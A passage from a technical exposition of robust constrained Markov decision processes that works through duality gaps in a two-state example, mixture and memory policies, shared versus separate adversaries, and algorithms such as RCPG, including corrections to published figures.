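Some numbers, calculated here for γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, show how convexity fails. In the worst case, the process spends a share of 0.690 of its time in state 1 if the policy always takes a, and 0.655 if it always takes b. An equal-weight average of the two occupancy measures puts 0.672 on state 1 and requires a policy that takes a with probability 0.513. For that policy state 1 is still the lowest, so the adversary always sends the system there, and the share is 0.690 again. The average is not the worst-case occupancy measure of any policy. (The occupancy measures printed in the paper's proof are those of the model without contamination, but its conclusion also holds with the correct ones.)

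This result means the standard proof of strong duality does not apply to RCMDPs. An RCMDP could still have a zero duality gap for some other reason, so Wang and colleagues wrote only that strong duality may not hold. According to Ma and colleagues, Ghosh made a similar observation in 2024, also without giving an example of a nonzero gap. Ma and colleagues present their own two-state example as the first.

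### The gap in the two-state example

The robust values of the policy that takes a1 with probability x are

robust reward = 2/(1 + 0.375x) and robust utility = 0.25x/(1 + 0.125x).

The formulas and the values of p and the discount factor come from Ma and colleagues. The threshold of 0.1 is new here, and all results that depend on it are again new calculations.

The constraint 0.25x/(1 + 0.125x) ≥ 0.1 requires x ≥ 8/19. Since the reward falls as x rises, x = 8/19 is optimal, and the primal optimum is 2/(1 + 3/19) = 19/11 ≈ 1.727. Compared with the case where p is known to be 0.5, protecting against the whole range of p doubles the probability of a1 from 4/19 to 8/19 and lowers the guaranteed reward from 1.9 to about 1.727.

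For the dual, consider how the Lagrangian changes with x. For λ below about 2.01 it falls all the way from x = 0 to x = 1. For λ above 3 it rises all the way. In between it first falls and then rises. Its maximum is therefore always at x = 0 or x = 1, where it equals

2 − 0.1λ at x = 0, and 16/11 + (11/90)λ at x = 1.

The dual function is the larger of the two expressions. The first decreases with λ and the second increases, so the minimum is where they are equal, at λ = 27/11 (about 2.455). The dual optimum is therefore 193/110 (about 1.755), which exceeds the primal optimum by a duality gap of 3/110 (about 0.027).

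| Multiplier λ | Lagrangian at x = 0 | Lagrangian at x = 8/19 (optimal) | Lagrangian at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 1.727 | 1.455 |
| 2 | 1.800 | 1.727 | 1.699 |
| 27/11 | 1.755 | 1.727 | 1.755 |
| 3 | 1.700 | 1.727 | 1.821 |

The optimal policy meets the constraint with equality, so its Lagrangian is 1.727 for every multiplier. The dual function never falls below 1.755, so for every multiplier, including those in the table, some other policy has a higher Lagrangian. Searching over multipliers and maximising the Lagrangian for each one will therefore not find the optimal policy.

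The trade-off curve shows why. Eliminating x from the two robust values gives

F(t) = 3/(1 + t) − 1, for t between 0 and 2/9.

This curve is convex, so it lies below the straight line between its endpoints. A line lowered from above therefore touches it only at one or both endpoints. At λ = 27/11 the line touches both, and its height at t = 0.1 is 1.755, while the curve's is 1.727. The curve's slope at t = 0.1 is −300/121, or about −2.479. At the multiplier that gives the line this slope, the optimal policy has the lowest Lagrangian of all stationary policies.

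The same calculation shows that the CMDP proof fails here because the worst-case occupancy measures for reward and utility must come from the same policy. In this example, under every policy, the worst model for reward is p = 0.25 and the worst model for utility is p = 0.75. The worst-case occupancy measures for reward therefore form a convex set, as do those for utility, so the non-convexity that Wang and colleagues found does not cause the failure.

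The equal-weight average of the occupancy measures of the policies x = 0 and x = 1 corresponds to the policy x = 8/19 under p = 0.25 and to x = 8/17 under p = 0.75. The policy x = 8/19 attains the average reward of 19/11, but its utility of 0.1 is below the average of 1/9. The policy x = 8/17 attains the average utility, but its reward of 1.7 is below the average. With one known model, a single policy would have attained both averages.

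The duality gap of 0.027 is only 1.6% of the optimal value, but a designer who relies on the dual can lose much more. At the optimal multiplier, the only stationary policies that maximise the Lagrangian are x = 0, which has no utility, and x = 1, which is feasible but guarantees a reward of only 1.455, 16% below the optimum. When p was known to be 0.5, the optimal policy was one of the maximisers.

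The gap exists even though Slater's condition holds. Under the worst model, the policy x = 1 exceeds the threshold by 11/90, or about 0.12. That margin is enough to bound the optimal multiplier, here by exactly 27/11. Wang and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for the RCMDP. Such a bound limits the search for the optimal multiplier to a finite interval, but does not make the optimal values of the dual and primal problems equal.

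The gap also depends on which policies are allowed. Mixture policies, which draw one stationary policy at random at the start and then follow it throughout, can reach 193/110 in this example. Ma and colleagues note that an earlier proof of strong duality by Zhang and co-authors relied on this kind of randomisation.

### The published figure of 21/22

Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 for their own threshold of 1, but the highest attainable worst-case utility is 2/9. Their primal formula assumes that the constraint can be met with equality, which at this threshold would require taking a1 with probability 8.

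The sign of the result is also a reason to doubt it. The paper defines the gap as primal minus dual. Under weak duality, this gap cannot be positive, but the paper's formulas give 1/2 − (−5/11) = 21/22. If a problem is infeasible, the multiplier can grow without limit and drive the Lagrangian of every policy down, so neither the primal nor the dual has a finite optimum.

Only the choice of threshold is wrong. The formulas are correct for any threshold between 0 and 2/9, and with 0.1 they give a gap of −3/110 in the paper's sign convention. The theorem that an RCMDP can have a non-zero duality gap therefore still holds, but the gap is much smaller than the paper reports. The paper's note on an earlier mistake concerns the convergence theorem for its algorithm and does not correct the 21/22.

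### When different worst models do no harm

If one model in the set is the worst for both reward and utility under every policy, the RCMDP is a CMDP with that model, and the duality gap is zero. The gap is also zero when the best unconstrained policy satisfies the constraint, because λ = 0 then solves the dual.

A zero gap is possible even when the worst models differ. Consider the two-state example with the contamination set, with p = 0.5 as the nominal value and δ = 0.1. For reward the adversary sends the system to s1, and for utility to s0. The robust values are then

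robust reward = 1.9/(1 + 0.225x) and robust utility = 0.45x/(1 + 0.225x).

The denominators are now the same, and eliminating x gives F(t) = 1.9 − 0.95t, a straight line, so strong duality holds for every feasible threshold. The contamination adversary adds the same jumps whichever action the policy takes, so choosing a1 raises the chance of moving to s1 by 0.45 in both worst cases. With p between 0.25 and 0.75, F is curved because choosing a1 raises that chance by 0.75 in the worst case for reward and by 0.25 in the worst case for utility.

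The duality gap remains when only the constraint is robust, as in the milder version that Mankowitz and colleagues studied. With p = 0.5 for reward and p = 0.75 for utility, the curve is F(t) = 8/(2 + t) − 2, which is still convex. At the threshold of 0.1, the gap is about 0.010, a little over a third of its size when both reward and utility are robust.

### A different strong duality

Papers on robust MDPs also use "strong duality" for a statement about the policy and the adversary, with no constraint or multiplier involved:

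max over π of min over P of R(π, P) = min over P of max over π of R(π, P).

Grand-Clément explains the two sides of the equality as a game. On the left, the decision-maker moves first, and the value is the most she can guarantee. On the right, the adversary moves first, and the value is the lowest the adversary can hold her to. The two sides are equal for convex s-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément and colleagues give an example of a set that is not s-rectangular for which they differ.

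The two-state example satisfies this kind of duality for both reward and utility. For reward, both sides equal 2, because the decision-maker can stay in s0 whatever p is. For utility, both sides equal 2/9, with x = 1 and p = 0.75. Yet the Lagrangian gap is 3/110. Rectangularity lets us swap the order of the policy and the adversary for one quantity at a time. The Lagrangian dual instead swaps the order of the policy and the multiplier, while two adversaries respond to the same policy. A theorem about strong duality in robust MDPs is therefore no evidence that a Lagrangian method is exact for an RCMDP.

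### How the gap changes with the uncertainty and the discount

The formulas of Ma and colleagues allow a more general view. Let k be the largest possible value of 1 − p divided by the smallest. It measures how much more effective a1 can be in the worst case for reward than in the worst case for utility. Multiplying the values by 1 − γ turns them into shares of time. If u is the worst-case share of time in s1, which produces utility, then the worst-case share of time in s0, which produces reward, is

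(1 − u)/(1 + (k − 1)u).

With k = 1 this is the straight line 1 − u. For any k above 1 it is convex, so even the slightest uncertainty about p bends the curve the wrong way. Let m be the largest attainable u, reached at x = 1. Subtracting the primal optimum from the dual optimum gives, for a feasible threshold b,

gap = bk [ 1/(1 + (k − 1)(1 − γ)b) − 1/(1 + (k − 1)m) ].

The duality gap is zero at both ends of the range of feasible thresholds and positive in between. At the lower end, the policy x = 0 is optimal, and at the upper end, only x = 1 is feasible. These policies correspond to the endpoints of the curve, and the curve has a supporting line at each endpoint.

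The following table keeps the threshold at 0.1 and the discount factor at 0.5, and widens the range of p around 0.5.

| Range of p | k | Primal optimum | Dual optimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 only | 1.00 | 1.900 | 1.900 | 0 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.854 | 1.862 | 0.008 |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 2.33 | 1.781 | 1.801 | 0.020 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.727 | 1.755 | 0.027 |
| 0.20 to 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.652 | 1.686 | 0.034 |
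| 0.15 to 0.85 | 5.67 | 1.541 | 1.573 | 0.032 |
| 0.11 to 0.89 | 8.09 | 1.403 | 1.409 | 0.007 |

For narrow ranges, the gap is roughly proportional to the width. It peaks at about 0.035 when p may deviate from 0.5 by about 0.32, then shrinks as the uncertainty keeps growing, because the constraint becomes so hard to satisfy that x = 1 is almost the only feasible policy. The problem becomes infeasible at a deviation of about 0.395, slightly beyond the last row. A small gap can therefore mean either that the uncertainty is mild or that the decision-maker has hardly any choice.

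The discount factor affects the size of all values, so a fair comparison across discount factors keeps the required share of time in s1 constant. The threshold of 0.1 at γ = 0.5 corresponds to a share of 0.05. The results below use this share at other discount factors, with p between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Discount factor | Threshold | Primal optimum | Dual optimum | Gap | Gap as share of the maximum reward value |
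|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.727 | 1.755 | 0.027 | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 8.636 | 8.903 | 0.267 | 2.7% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 86.36 | 89.26 | 2.90 | 2.9% |

The primal optimum is about 86.4% of the maximum in every row because the formula for the curve in terms of shares does not contain γ. γ changes only the curve's length. When later steps count for more, always taking a1 leads to a larger share of time in s1, so the curve extends further to the right and the straight line between its ends passes higher above the point of interest. As γ approaches 1, the relative gap levels off at about 2.9%, while the absolute gap grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

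## Whether stationary policies are enough

The duality gap in the two-state example arises because the policies have to be stationary. Mixture policies, which randomly choose a stationary policy once at the start, close the gap, and policies with memory can earn even more reward. Neither would improve on stationary policies in a CMDP with one known model, or in an unconstrained robust MDP with a convex, rectangular uncertainty set.

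### Robust problems without constraints

For a closed, convex, s-rectangular set, Grand-Clément proves in three steps that some stationary policy does as well as any policy with memory. No policy can guarantee more than the decision-maker could earn if the adversary had to reveal its model first. Once the model is known, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which has an optimal stationary policy. Finally, the max-min equality from the end of the previous section implies that the best stationary policy guarantees as much when the adversary moves second as the decision-maker could earn if the adversary moved first.

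This stationary policy may have to randomise. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and two actions in which the only optimal probability for one of the actions is √3 − 1, or about 0.73, although all the data are simple fractions or integers. With a closed (s,a)-rectangular set, some deterministic policy is optimal even if the set is not convex, because the adversary can choose the worst distribution for each action regardless of how often the policy takes it.

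Convexity matters for s-rectangular sets. In the example with two swapped actions, let p be either 0 or 1, with a reward of 1 in the good state and γ = 0.5. The best stationary policy guarantees 1/3, while a policy with memory that keeps using whichever action works guarantees 5/12. If p can also take any value in between, the set is convex, and p = 0.5 limits every policy to 1/3.

Without rectangularity, an optimal policy may need memory because observations in one state can provide information about the model that improves decisions in another. However, Grand-Clément and colleagues report that a deterministic stationary policy is optimal when the uncertainty set is convex and r-rectangular and rewards do not depend on the next state.

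### A mixture that beats every stationary policy

The two-state example has a convex (s,a)-rectangular set, so without the constraint a deterministic stationary policy would be optimal. With the threshold of 0.1, the best stationary policy randomises with x = 8/19 and guarantees a reward of 1.727. (The numbers for this example are again new calculations.)

A mixture that follows the policy x = 1 with probability 0.45 and x = 0 otherwise has a worst-case utility of 0.45 · 2/9 = 0.1, exactly the threshold. Its worst-case reward is 0.45 · 16/11 + 0.55 · 2 = 193/110, or about 1.755. This is more than any feasible stationary policy can guarantee, and it equals the dual optimum from the previous section.

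If the model were known, the mixture would have no advantage over the stationary policy with the same occupancy measure. Under uncertainty, that stationary policy depends on the model. It is x = 8/19 ≈ 0.421 if p = 0.75 and x = 72/193 ≈ 0.373 if p = 0.25.

The two numbers differ because runs that always take a1 spend less time in s0 when a1 works well. Those runs then account for a smaller share of all the time spent in s0, so the mixture takes a1 less often there, even though it doesn't observe p. A stationary policy must use the same x whatever p is. With x = 0.373, its utility at p = 0.75 would be only 0.089, and with x = 0.421, it gives up more reward than the mixture at p = 0.25.

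### Why mixing restores strong duality

Suppose a mixture draws policy πᵢ with probability αᵢ. Under a single model P its reward value is the weighted average of the values R(πᵢ, P), and therefore

min over P of Σ αᵢ R(πᵢ, P) ≥ Σ αᵢ [ min over P of R(πᵢ, P) ].

A mixture's robust value is at least the weighted average of its members' robust values, because the adversary must choose one model for the whole mixture but could choose a different model for each member if they were evaluated separately. The same holds for utility.

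If one mixture is optimal for a threshold t₁ and another for t₂, tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a third mixture. Its robust utility is at least (t₁ + t₂)/2, and its robust reward is at least the average of the two optimal rewards. The trade-off curve for mixtures is therefore concave, so by the supporting-line argument the duality gap is zero whenever Slater's condition holds. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the uncertainty set.

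The two sides of the inequality correspond to an adversary that does not see the draw and one that does. They are equal in the two-state example, because the worst models are the same whichever policy is drawn. They differ in the example with swapped actions. There, a fair draw between "always the first action" and "always the second" guarantees nothing if the adversary sees the draw, but it guarantees 1/3 if the adversary does not, because one of the two policies succeeds whatever p is.

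If the adversary sees which policy is drawn from a mixture, the mixture's Lagrangian is the average of its members' Lagrangians, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Allowing mixtures therefore leaves the dual function unchanged and raises the primal optimum to the dual optimum. The duality gap for stationary policies is exactly the reward the decision-maker gives up by not mixing. If the adversary does not see which policy is drawn, mixing may increase the reward by more than the duality gap.

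### The theorem of Zhang and colleagues

In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024) proved strong duality for RCMDPs with (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty sets under Slater's condition. Their policies are finite mixtures of deterministic stationary policies. They define a mixture's robust value as the weighted average of its members' robust values, as if the adversary saw which policy was drawn before choosing the transition model.

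This is compatible with the positive duality gap that Ma and colleagues found, because they define a policy as a map from states to action probabilities, which excludes mixtures of policies.

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues is a repeated game between a player who chooses policies and a player who chooses multipliers. In each round:

1. The policy player finds a best response, a policy that maximises the Lagrangian for the current multiplier.
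2. The algorithm forms a mixture that gives equal weight to every policy found so far, and also averages the multipliers.
3. It computes how much the policy player could still gain against the average multiplier, and the multiplier player against the mixture. If the total is below a tolerance, it returns the mixture.
4. Otherwise the multiplier player updates the multiplier with an online learning method whose average regret tends to zero, such as online gradient descent.

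(The paper prints the Lagrangian with a minus sign before the multiplier although its constraints are lower limits. The description here uses the sign that fits the constraints.)

In the two-state example, suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and changes in small steps proportional to the constraint violation. At first the best response is x = 0, which falls short of the threshold by 0.1, so the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier passes 27/11, the best response is x = 1, which exceeds the threshold by 11/90, so the multiplier falls. It then hovers around 27/11, and in the long run 45% of the rounds produce x = 1. The mixture approaches the optimal one, although no round produces a policy close to x = 8/19.

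Convergence requires exact evaluation and exact best responses, which are the difficult part. In an ordinary MDP, we can improve a policy by picking in each state the action that looks best given the current value estimates. Zhang and colleagues give a similar backup for the Lagrangian of an RCMDP, and it is a contraction. But its correction terms for the two worst cases depend on what the policy does in all states, so we cannot choose the best action in each state separately.

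They then prove more generally that no backup can be both linear in each state's action probabilities and a γ-contraction that converges to the Lagrangian value of every policy for every multiplier. This rules out the usual value and policy iteration with greedy choices, but not other ways of finding a best response. In the two-state example, comparing x = 0 with x = 1 is enough to find one.

### The case with a complete guarantee

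Zhang and colleagues obtain a complete, efficient method for the contamination set by also assuming a fail state that the system can never leave and that gives no reward or utility. All rewards and utilities are non-negative, so the fail state is always the worst state, with a value of 0. The term for the adversary's jump therefore drops out of the backup, leaving the backup of an ordinary MDP with discount factor γ(1 − β), where β is the probability of contamination. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds the best response. The thresholds and the final evaluation still use the original γ.

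The assumption also removes the need for mixtures. For every policy, the model in which every contaminated step leads to the fail state is the worst for both the reward and each utility. The RCMDP is then a CMDP with that one model, so a stationary policy can replace the final mixture. The difficulty in the two-state example therefore does not arise in the case that Zhang and colleagues can solve efficiently.

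They tested the method on a simulated car-racing task with two constraints, one on slow driving and one on driving near the edge of the track. States far off the track counted as fail states. The baseline had a discount factor of 0.95 and no robustness. The two robust versions were trained with discount factors of 0.925 and 0.90, which correspond to contamination probabilities of about 2.6% and 5.3%. Each version ran for 25 rounds, enough to bring the estimated duality gap below 0.01, and returned an equal mixture of 25 policies.

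The researchers then changed the car's engine power, inertia, braking strength and steering angle. The versions trained with smaller discount factors met the constraints under more of these changes, and for some steering changes they also got a better objective value. All the results are averages over the mixture, so they do not show how many of the 25 policies would have met the constraints on their own.

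### What a mixture delivers in a single run

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture may have a large variance, and that any single policy in it might violate the constraints if used consistently. In the two-state example, 55% of runs follow x = 0 and produce no utility.

The constraint in an RCMDP is always an average over random outcomes, so even a stationary policy has runs with little utility. Over a long horizon, though, chance variation averages out within each run under a stationary policy but not under a mixture. With γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 5, the optimal mixture guarantees a reward of 89.3, compared with 86.4 for the best stationary policy. The mixture follows x = 1 with probability 0.252, so about three runs in four yield no utility. At p = 0.75, the stationary policy's utility has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of only about 1.5.

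How much this matters depends on the purpose of the constraint. If a company operates a thousand machines and the constraint applies to their total output or energy use, the company can assign x = 1 to 252 of them and meet the constraint across the fleet. But if the constraint is meant to protect each machine, or the people near it, a random draw that leaves three-quarters of the machines unprotected is hardly acceptable.

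### Policies with memory

For any mixture, Grand-Clément constructs a single policy with memory that produces the same distribution of runs under every model, so a mixture does not need a separate draw at the start. In each state, this policy weights the action probabilities of the mixture's members by how likely each member was to have taken the actions so far. The transition probabilities cancel out of these weights, so the construction does not require knowing the model. In the two-state example, the policy takes a1 with probability 0.45 at the first step and then repeats its first choice whenever it is in s0.

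Any two policies with memory can be averaged in the same way, so the trade-off curve for the class of all such policies is also concave. Strong duality therefore holds for this class too, under Slater's condition.

Memory can also achieve more than imitate a mixture. Consider the following deterministic policy for the two-state example: take a0 once, then take a1 until the system reaches s1 for the first time, and from then on always take a0. From the second step, the utility value V satisfies

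V = 0.5[(1 − p) · 1 + pV], which gives V = 0.5(1 − p)/(1 − 0.5p).

The initial wait halves the utility to 0.1 at p = 0.75, which is exactly the threshold, and to 0.214 at p = 0.25. Since reward and utility add up to 2, the worst-case reward is 1.786, at p = 0.25.

| Policy | Utility at p = 0.75 (worst case) | Utility at p = 0.25 | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best stationary policy, x = 8/19 | 0.100 | 0.273 | 1.727 |
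| Mixture of x = 0 and x = 1 | 0.100 | 0.245 | 1.755 |
| Wait once, then a1 until s1 is reached | 0.100 | 0.214 | 1.786 |

All three policies only just meet the constraint when a1 works badly. When a1 works well, they deliver more utility than the constraint requires, and each surplus unit reduces the reward by one unit. The policy with memory has the smallest surplus because it stops after one visit to s1, however early that visit comes. It also avoids the main objection to mixtures, since every run eventually reaches s1.

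No policy can do much better in this example. Suppose the adversary could choose only p = 0.25 or p = 0.75, which can only help the decision-maker. A failure is three times as likely under p = 0.75 as under p = 0.25, and a success is a third as likely, so the policy needs to track only the number of failures minus the number of successes. After its first attempt, the best policy keeps trying as long as failures outnumber successes, with a random draw at the start to bring the utility down to the threshold. It earns 1.788, so no policy can earn more than that when the adversary can choose from the full range of p.

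Memory helps in an RCMDP because the adversary reveals two models, one for reward and one for utility, and a stationary policy may not be optimal for a problem with two models. The argument for unconstrained problems breaks down for the same reason, since it relied on the decision-maker facing an ordinary MDP once the adversary had revealed its model.

Grand-Clément gives an example of such a problem with two possible models and γ = 0.5. In the first model, action a1 gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, while a2 has no effect. In the second, a2 gives a reward of 4 and ends the process, while a1 has no effect. Taking a1 and then a2 earns 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. A stationary policy that earns 2 in the second model has to take a1 with probability 2/3, which earns only 0.8 in the first.

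The drawback of memory is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Grand-Clément shows that, because of discounting, a nearly optimal policy can become stationary after finitely many steps, once the remaining rewards are negligible. But with γ = 0.99, the remaining rewards are worth less than 1% of the maximum only after 459 steps. The two-state example needs far less memory, since its policy depends only on whether the agent has waited and whether it has reached s1.

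## One adversary for reward and constraint, or one for each

In the RCMDP as defined so far, the worst model for reward may differ from the worst model for utility. A real system has only one transition model, so several algorithms train against a single worst model. Their designers must choose what that model should be worst for, and one common choice protects the constraint less than ignoring the uncertainty would.

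### Three formulations

The first formulation is the RCMDP itself, which takes the minimum over 𝒫 separately for reward and for utility. Ma and colleagues allow several constraints and give each its own minimum, so a problem with three constraints can involve four different worst models. With one constraint, the Lagrangian is

L_sep(π, λ) = min R(π, P) + λ[ min U(π, P) − b ].

The second formulation has a single adversary that minimises the whole Lagrangian:

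L_sh(π, λ) = min { R(π, P) + λ[ U(π, P) − b ] }.

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) uses this version, written in terms of costs, for a mirror descent algorithm.

The third formulation looks for the model P⁺ that minimises the reward value of the policy π, and evaluates both quantities there:

maximise over π R(π, P⁺), subject to U(π, P⁺) ≥ b.

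Bossens (2023) defines the RCMDP this way in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, and adds that P⁺ may instead be the worst model for the constraint.

### When sharing the adversary changes nothing

The first two formulations have the same primal problem. Suppose a single adversary knows the policy and picks both the model and the multiplier λ, which has no upper limit. If the policy meets the constraint under every model, the term with λ is never negative, so the adversary does best with λ = 0 and the model that gives the lowest reward value. If the policy violates the constraint under some model, the adversary can pick that model and raise λ to make the Lagrangian arbitrarily low. Separate adversaries give the same result in both cases, so the feasible policies and their guaranteed rewards are the same.

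This argument needs an unbounded multiplier. If λ cannot exceed a cap Λ, the shared adversary's minimum becomes

min { R(π, P) − Λ max(0, b − U(π, P)) },

and the policy that maximises it may violate the constraint slightly. In the two-state example (all numbers for it in this section are new calculations), a cap of 10 leads to x ≈ 0.355 and a worst-case utility of 0.085 instead of 0.1. With a cap of 500 the utility is 0.0997, but no finite cap gives exactly 0.1. To expose a small violation, the shared adversary has to use p = 0.75, where the reward value is about 1.9. A small penalty then still leaves the total above 1.727, the best guaranteed reward of a feasible stationary policy. Separate adversaries subtract the penalty from the reward value at p = 0.25, and any cap of at least 30/11, or about 2.73, makes the optimal policy feasible.

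In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) maximise the capped expression for a related problem. Their adversary is a second agent whose actions influence the next state, such as a driver who refuses to let an autonomous car merge. They begin with separate minima for reward and utility, note that the two cannot be combined for a given multiplier, and then use the penalty with one adversary as a surrogate. Their theorem lets the multiplier grow with the number of training episodes, which fits the finding that a fixed multiplier may leave a small violation.

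### A looser dual bound

Most Lagrangian algorithms work on the dual problem, where the policy responds to a given λ. The shared adversary makes a difference there. The minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the separate minima, so for every policy and every λ

L_sh(π, λ) ≥ L_sep(π, λ).

The inequality still holds after maximising over policies and then minimising over λ, so the shared dual optimum is at least the separate dual optimum, which is at least the primal optimum.

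In the two-state example reward and utility add up to 2 under every model, so the shared Lagrangian is the minimum over p of

2 − 0.1λ + (λ − 1)U.

For λ below 1, the best policy is x = 0, and the dual function is 2 − 0.1λ. For λ above 1, the adversary chooses p = 0.75 to keep U low, the best policy is x = 1, and the dual function is 2 − 0.1λ + (2/9)(λ − 1). Its minimum over λ is 1.9, at λ = 1.

| Quantity | Value in the two-state example | Gap to the primal optimum |
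|---|---|---|
| Primal optimum (stationary policies) | 19/11 ≈ 1.727 | 0 |
| Dual optimum, separate adversaries | 193/110 ≈ 1.755 | 3/110 ≈ 0.027 |
| Dual optimum, shared adversary | 1.9 | 19/110 ≈ 0.173 |

The shared gap is more than six times as large. The value 1.9 is also what the decision-maker could earn if she knew p, whatever p is, and this is no coincidence. For a fixed λ the shared Lagrangian is the robust value of a single combined reward. If the uncertainty set is closed, convex and rectangular, the max-min equality for robust MDPs lets the adversary move first. The dual then minimises over λ and P together, and for each P strong duality for CMDPs turns the minimum over λ into the ordinary constrained optimum. Hence

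shared dual optimum = minimum over P of the best reward value in the CMDP with model P.

The shared bound thus measures how much a decision-maker could earn in an easier problem, where she learns the model before choosing her policy. Policies with memory do not close the gap. The bound stays at 1.9 because memory does not help in an unconstrained robust MDP with such a set, and no policy can guarantee more than 1.788 in the two-state example.

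Bossens and Nitanda assume a version of Slater's condition in which every model has some policy that meets the constraints with a margin, and they list a zero duality gap among its consequences. The gap is zero for each model on its own, but it need not be zero for the shared Lagrangian. The two-state example satisfies their condition, since x = 1 meets the constraint with a margin under every p, yet its shared Lagrangian has a duality gap of 0.173.

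### What the looser bound buys

The advantage of the shared adversary is computational. For a fixed λ, L_sh is the robust value of the reward r + λc, minus the constant λb. This is an ordinary RMDP, and with an (s,a)-rectangular set the backup

v(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + λc(s, a) + γ min Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) }

converges to the best robust value. Choosing the maximising action in each state gives an optimal policy.

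At λ = 2, for example, the combined reward is 1 in s0 and 2 in s1. State s1 is then worth more than s0, so the adversary makes a1 as unreliable as possible by setting p = 0.75. Repeated backups give v(s0) = 20/9 when the policy always takes a1, compared with 2 when it never does. Subtracting λb = 0.2 from 20/9 gives 2.022, the value of the dual function at λ = 2.

Robust value iteration fails on the Lagrangian when reward and constraint have separate adversaries, even if the multiplier is fixed. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) stress this point in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, and it agrees with the impossibility result of Zhang and colleagues. Each next state has one worst-case value for reward and another for utility, and these come from different models, so a single number per state is not enough to compare actions.

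However, solving the easier problem exactly may give little information about the original one. In the two-state example, the backup returns x = 0 for every λ below 1 and x = 1 for every λ above 1. At λ = 1, all policies tie at 1.9 under all models, so the search over multipliers never singles out x = 8/19.

### Checking the constraint in the wrong model

The third formulation also changes the primal problem. In the two-state example, p = 0.25 is the worst model for reward but the best for utility, so the constraint applies in the model where it is easiest to satisfy.

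At p = 0.25 the constraint requires 0.75x ≥ 2/19, so the optimal policy has x = 8/57 (about 0.14) and a reward value of 1.9. At p = 0.75 this policy has a utility of 1/29 (about 0.034), roughly a third of the threshold. Even at the nominal p = 0.5, its utility is only 0.068.

| Model in which the designer checks the constraint | Model in which she evaluates reward | Optimal x | Reported reward | Guaranteed reward | Guaranteed utility |
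|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75 (worst for utility) | p = 0.25 (worst for reward) | 8/19 | 1.727 | 1.727 | 0.100 |
| p = 0.25 | p = 0.25 | 8/57 | 1.900 | 1.900 | 0.034 |
| p = 0.75 | p = 0.75 | 8/19 | 1.900 | 1.727 | 0.100 |
| p = 0.5 (nominal) | p = 0.5 | 4/19 | 1.900 | 1.854 | 0.051 |

The designer who ignores the uncertainty gets a worst-case utility of 0.051, which is too low but still higher than the third formulation's 0.034. This can happen wherever reward and constraint compete, because a model that is bad for one is then often good for the other.

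Using the worst model for the constraint to evaluate both the reward and the constraint, as in the third row, is much safer. The resulting policy is feasible under every model, and only the reported reward is too high. The policy is also optimal in this example, but it need not be in general, because this version does not account for the reward's own worst case. With several constraints, there may also be no single model that is the worst for all of them.

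### The model that RCPG trains against

Russel and colleagues state the RCMDP with separate worst models and write down the matching Lagrangian, but they replace the two models with one when they derive the policy update. They argue that costs and constraint costs arise together along the same trajectory, so a user should pick whichever worst model matters more and evaluate both quantities under it. A deployed system does follow only one model, but nobody knows in advance which one. Using two minima covers every possibility without assuming that the system follows two models at once.

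Their algorithm, Robust Constrained Policy Gradient (RCPG), uses a 1-norm ball around the nominal distribution of each state-action pair. Each iteration has two parts:

1. It simulates an episode. At each step it samples an action from the policy, records the cost and the constraint cost, finds the worst next-state distribution in the ball according to the estimated future costs, and samples the next state from that distribution.
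2. It goes through the episode backwards and accumulates the discounted cost g and the discounted constraint cost h. At each step it adjusts the policy parameters in proportion to g + λh times the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, and then increases λ by a small multiple of h minus the budget.

The multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. (The printed algorithm picks the distribution with the lowest future cost and moves the policy towards higher cost. For a problem that minimises cost, both signs should be reversed.)

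The written derivation still updates the multiplier with the worst model for the constraint, but the algorithm takes both g and h from a single simulated episode. When that episode uses the worst model for cost, the algorithm solves the third formulation. In the two-state example, the multiplier would stop rising as soon as the utility reached 0.1 at p = 0.25. According to Bossens, Russel and colleagues used the worst model for cost in their experiments and suggested the worst model for the constraint as an alternative. For their inventory problem, they report the distribution of returns but no constraint costs, so it is unclear whether the constraint held. The actor-critic algorithm in *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021) also samples next states from the worst distribution for the value function.

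Whether RCPG's update follows the correct gradient is a separate dispute.

### Two variants with a shared adversary

Bossens has three objections to RCPG. It protects either the reward or the constraint, but not their combination. It also trains the policy against the worst case from the first episode, before the policy has learned anything useful. Finally, the worst model can change abruptly. To find the worst distribution in a 1-norm ball, the algorithm sorts the next states by value and moves as much probability as the radius allows from the best states to the worst one. If the value estimate wrongly ranks some state last, the model shifts probability to that state for many state-action pairs simultaneously.

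His first variant, RCPG with Robust Lagrangian, addresses only the first objection. It ranks next states by V − λC, where V is the estimated reward value, C the estimated constraint cost and λ the multiplier, and otherwise works like RCPG. The reward and constraint share one adversary, as in the second formulation, and λ determines whether it picks the worst case for the reward or for the constraint. In the two-state example, it picks p = 0.25 when λ is below 1, so it checks the constraint in the same easy model as the third formulation, and p = 0.75 when λ is above 1.

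The second variant, Adversarial RCPG, replaces the sorting with a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a distribution over next states. Training first fits this network to the nominal model. It then repeats these steps:

1. Simulate an episode with actions from the policy and next states from the adversary's network.
2. Going backwards, compute V and C from each time step onwards. Raise the log-probability of each action in proportion to V − λC, and change λ in proportion to C minus the budget.
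3. Change the adversary's network in the opposite direction, so that next states with a high V − λC become less likely, and add a penalty for straying outside the ball around the nominal model.
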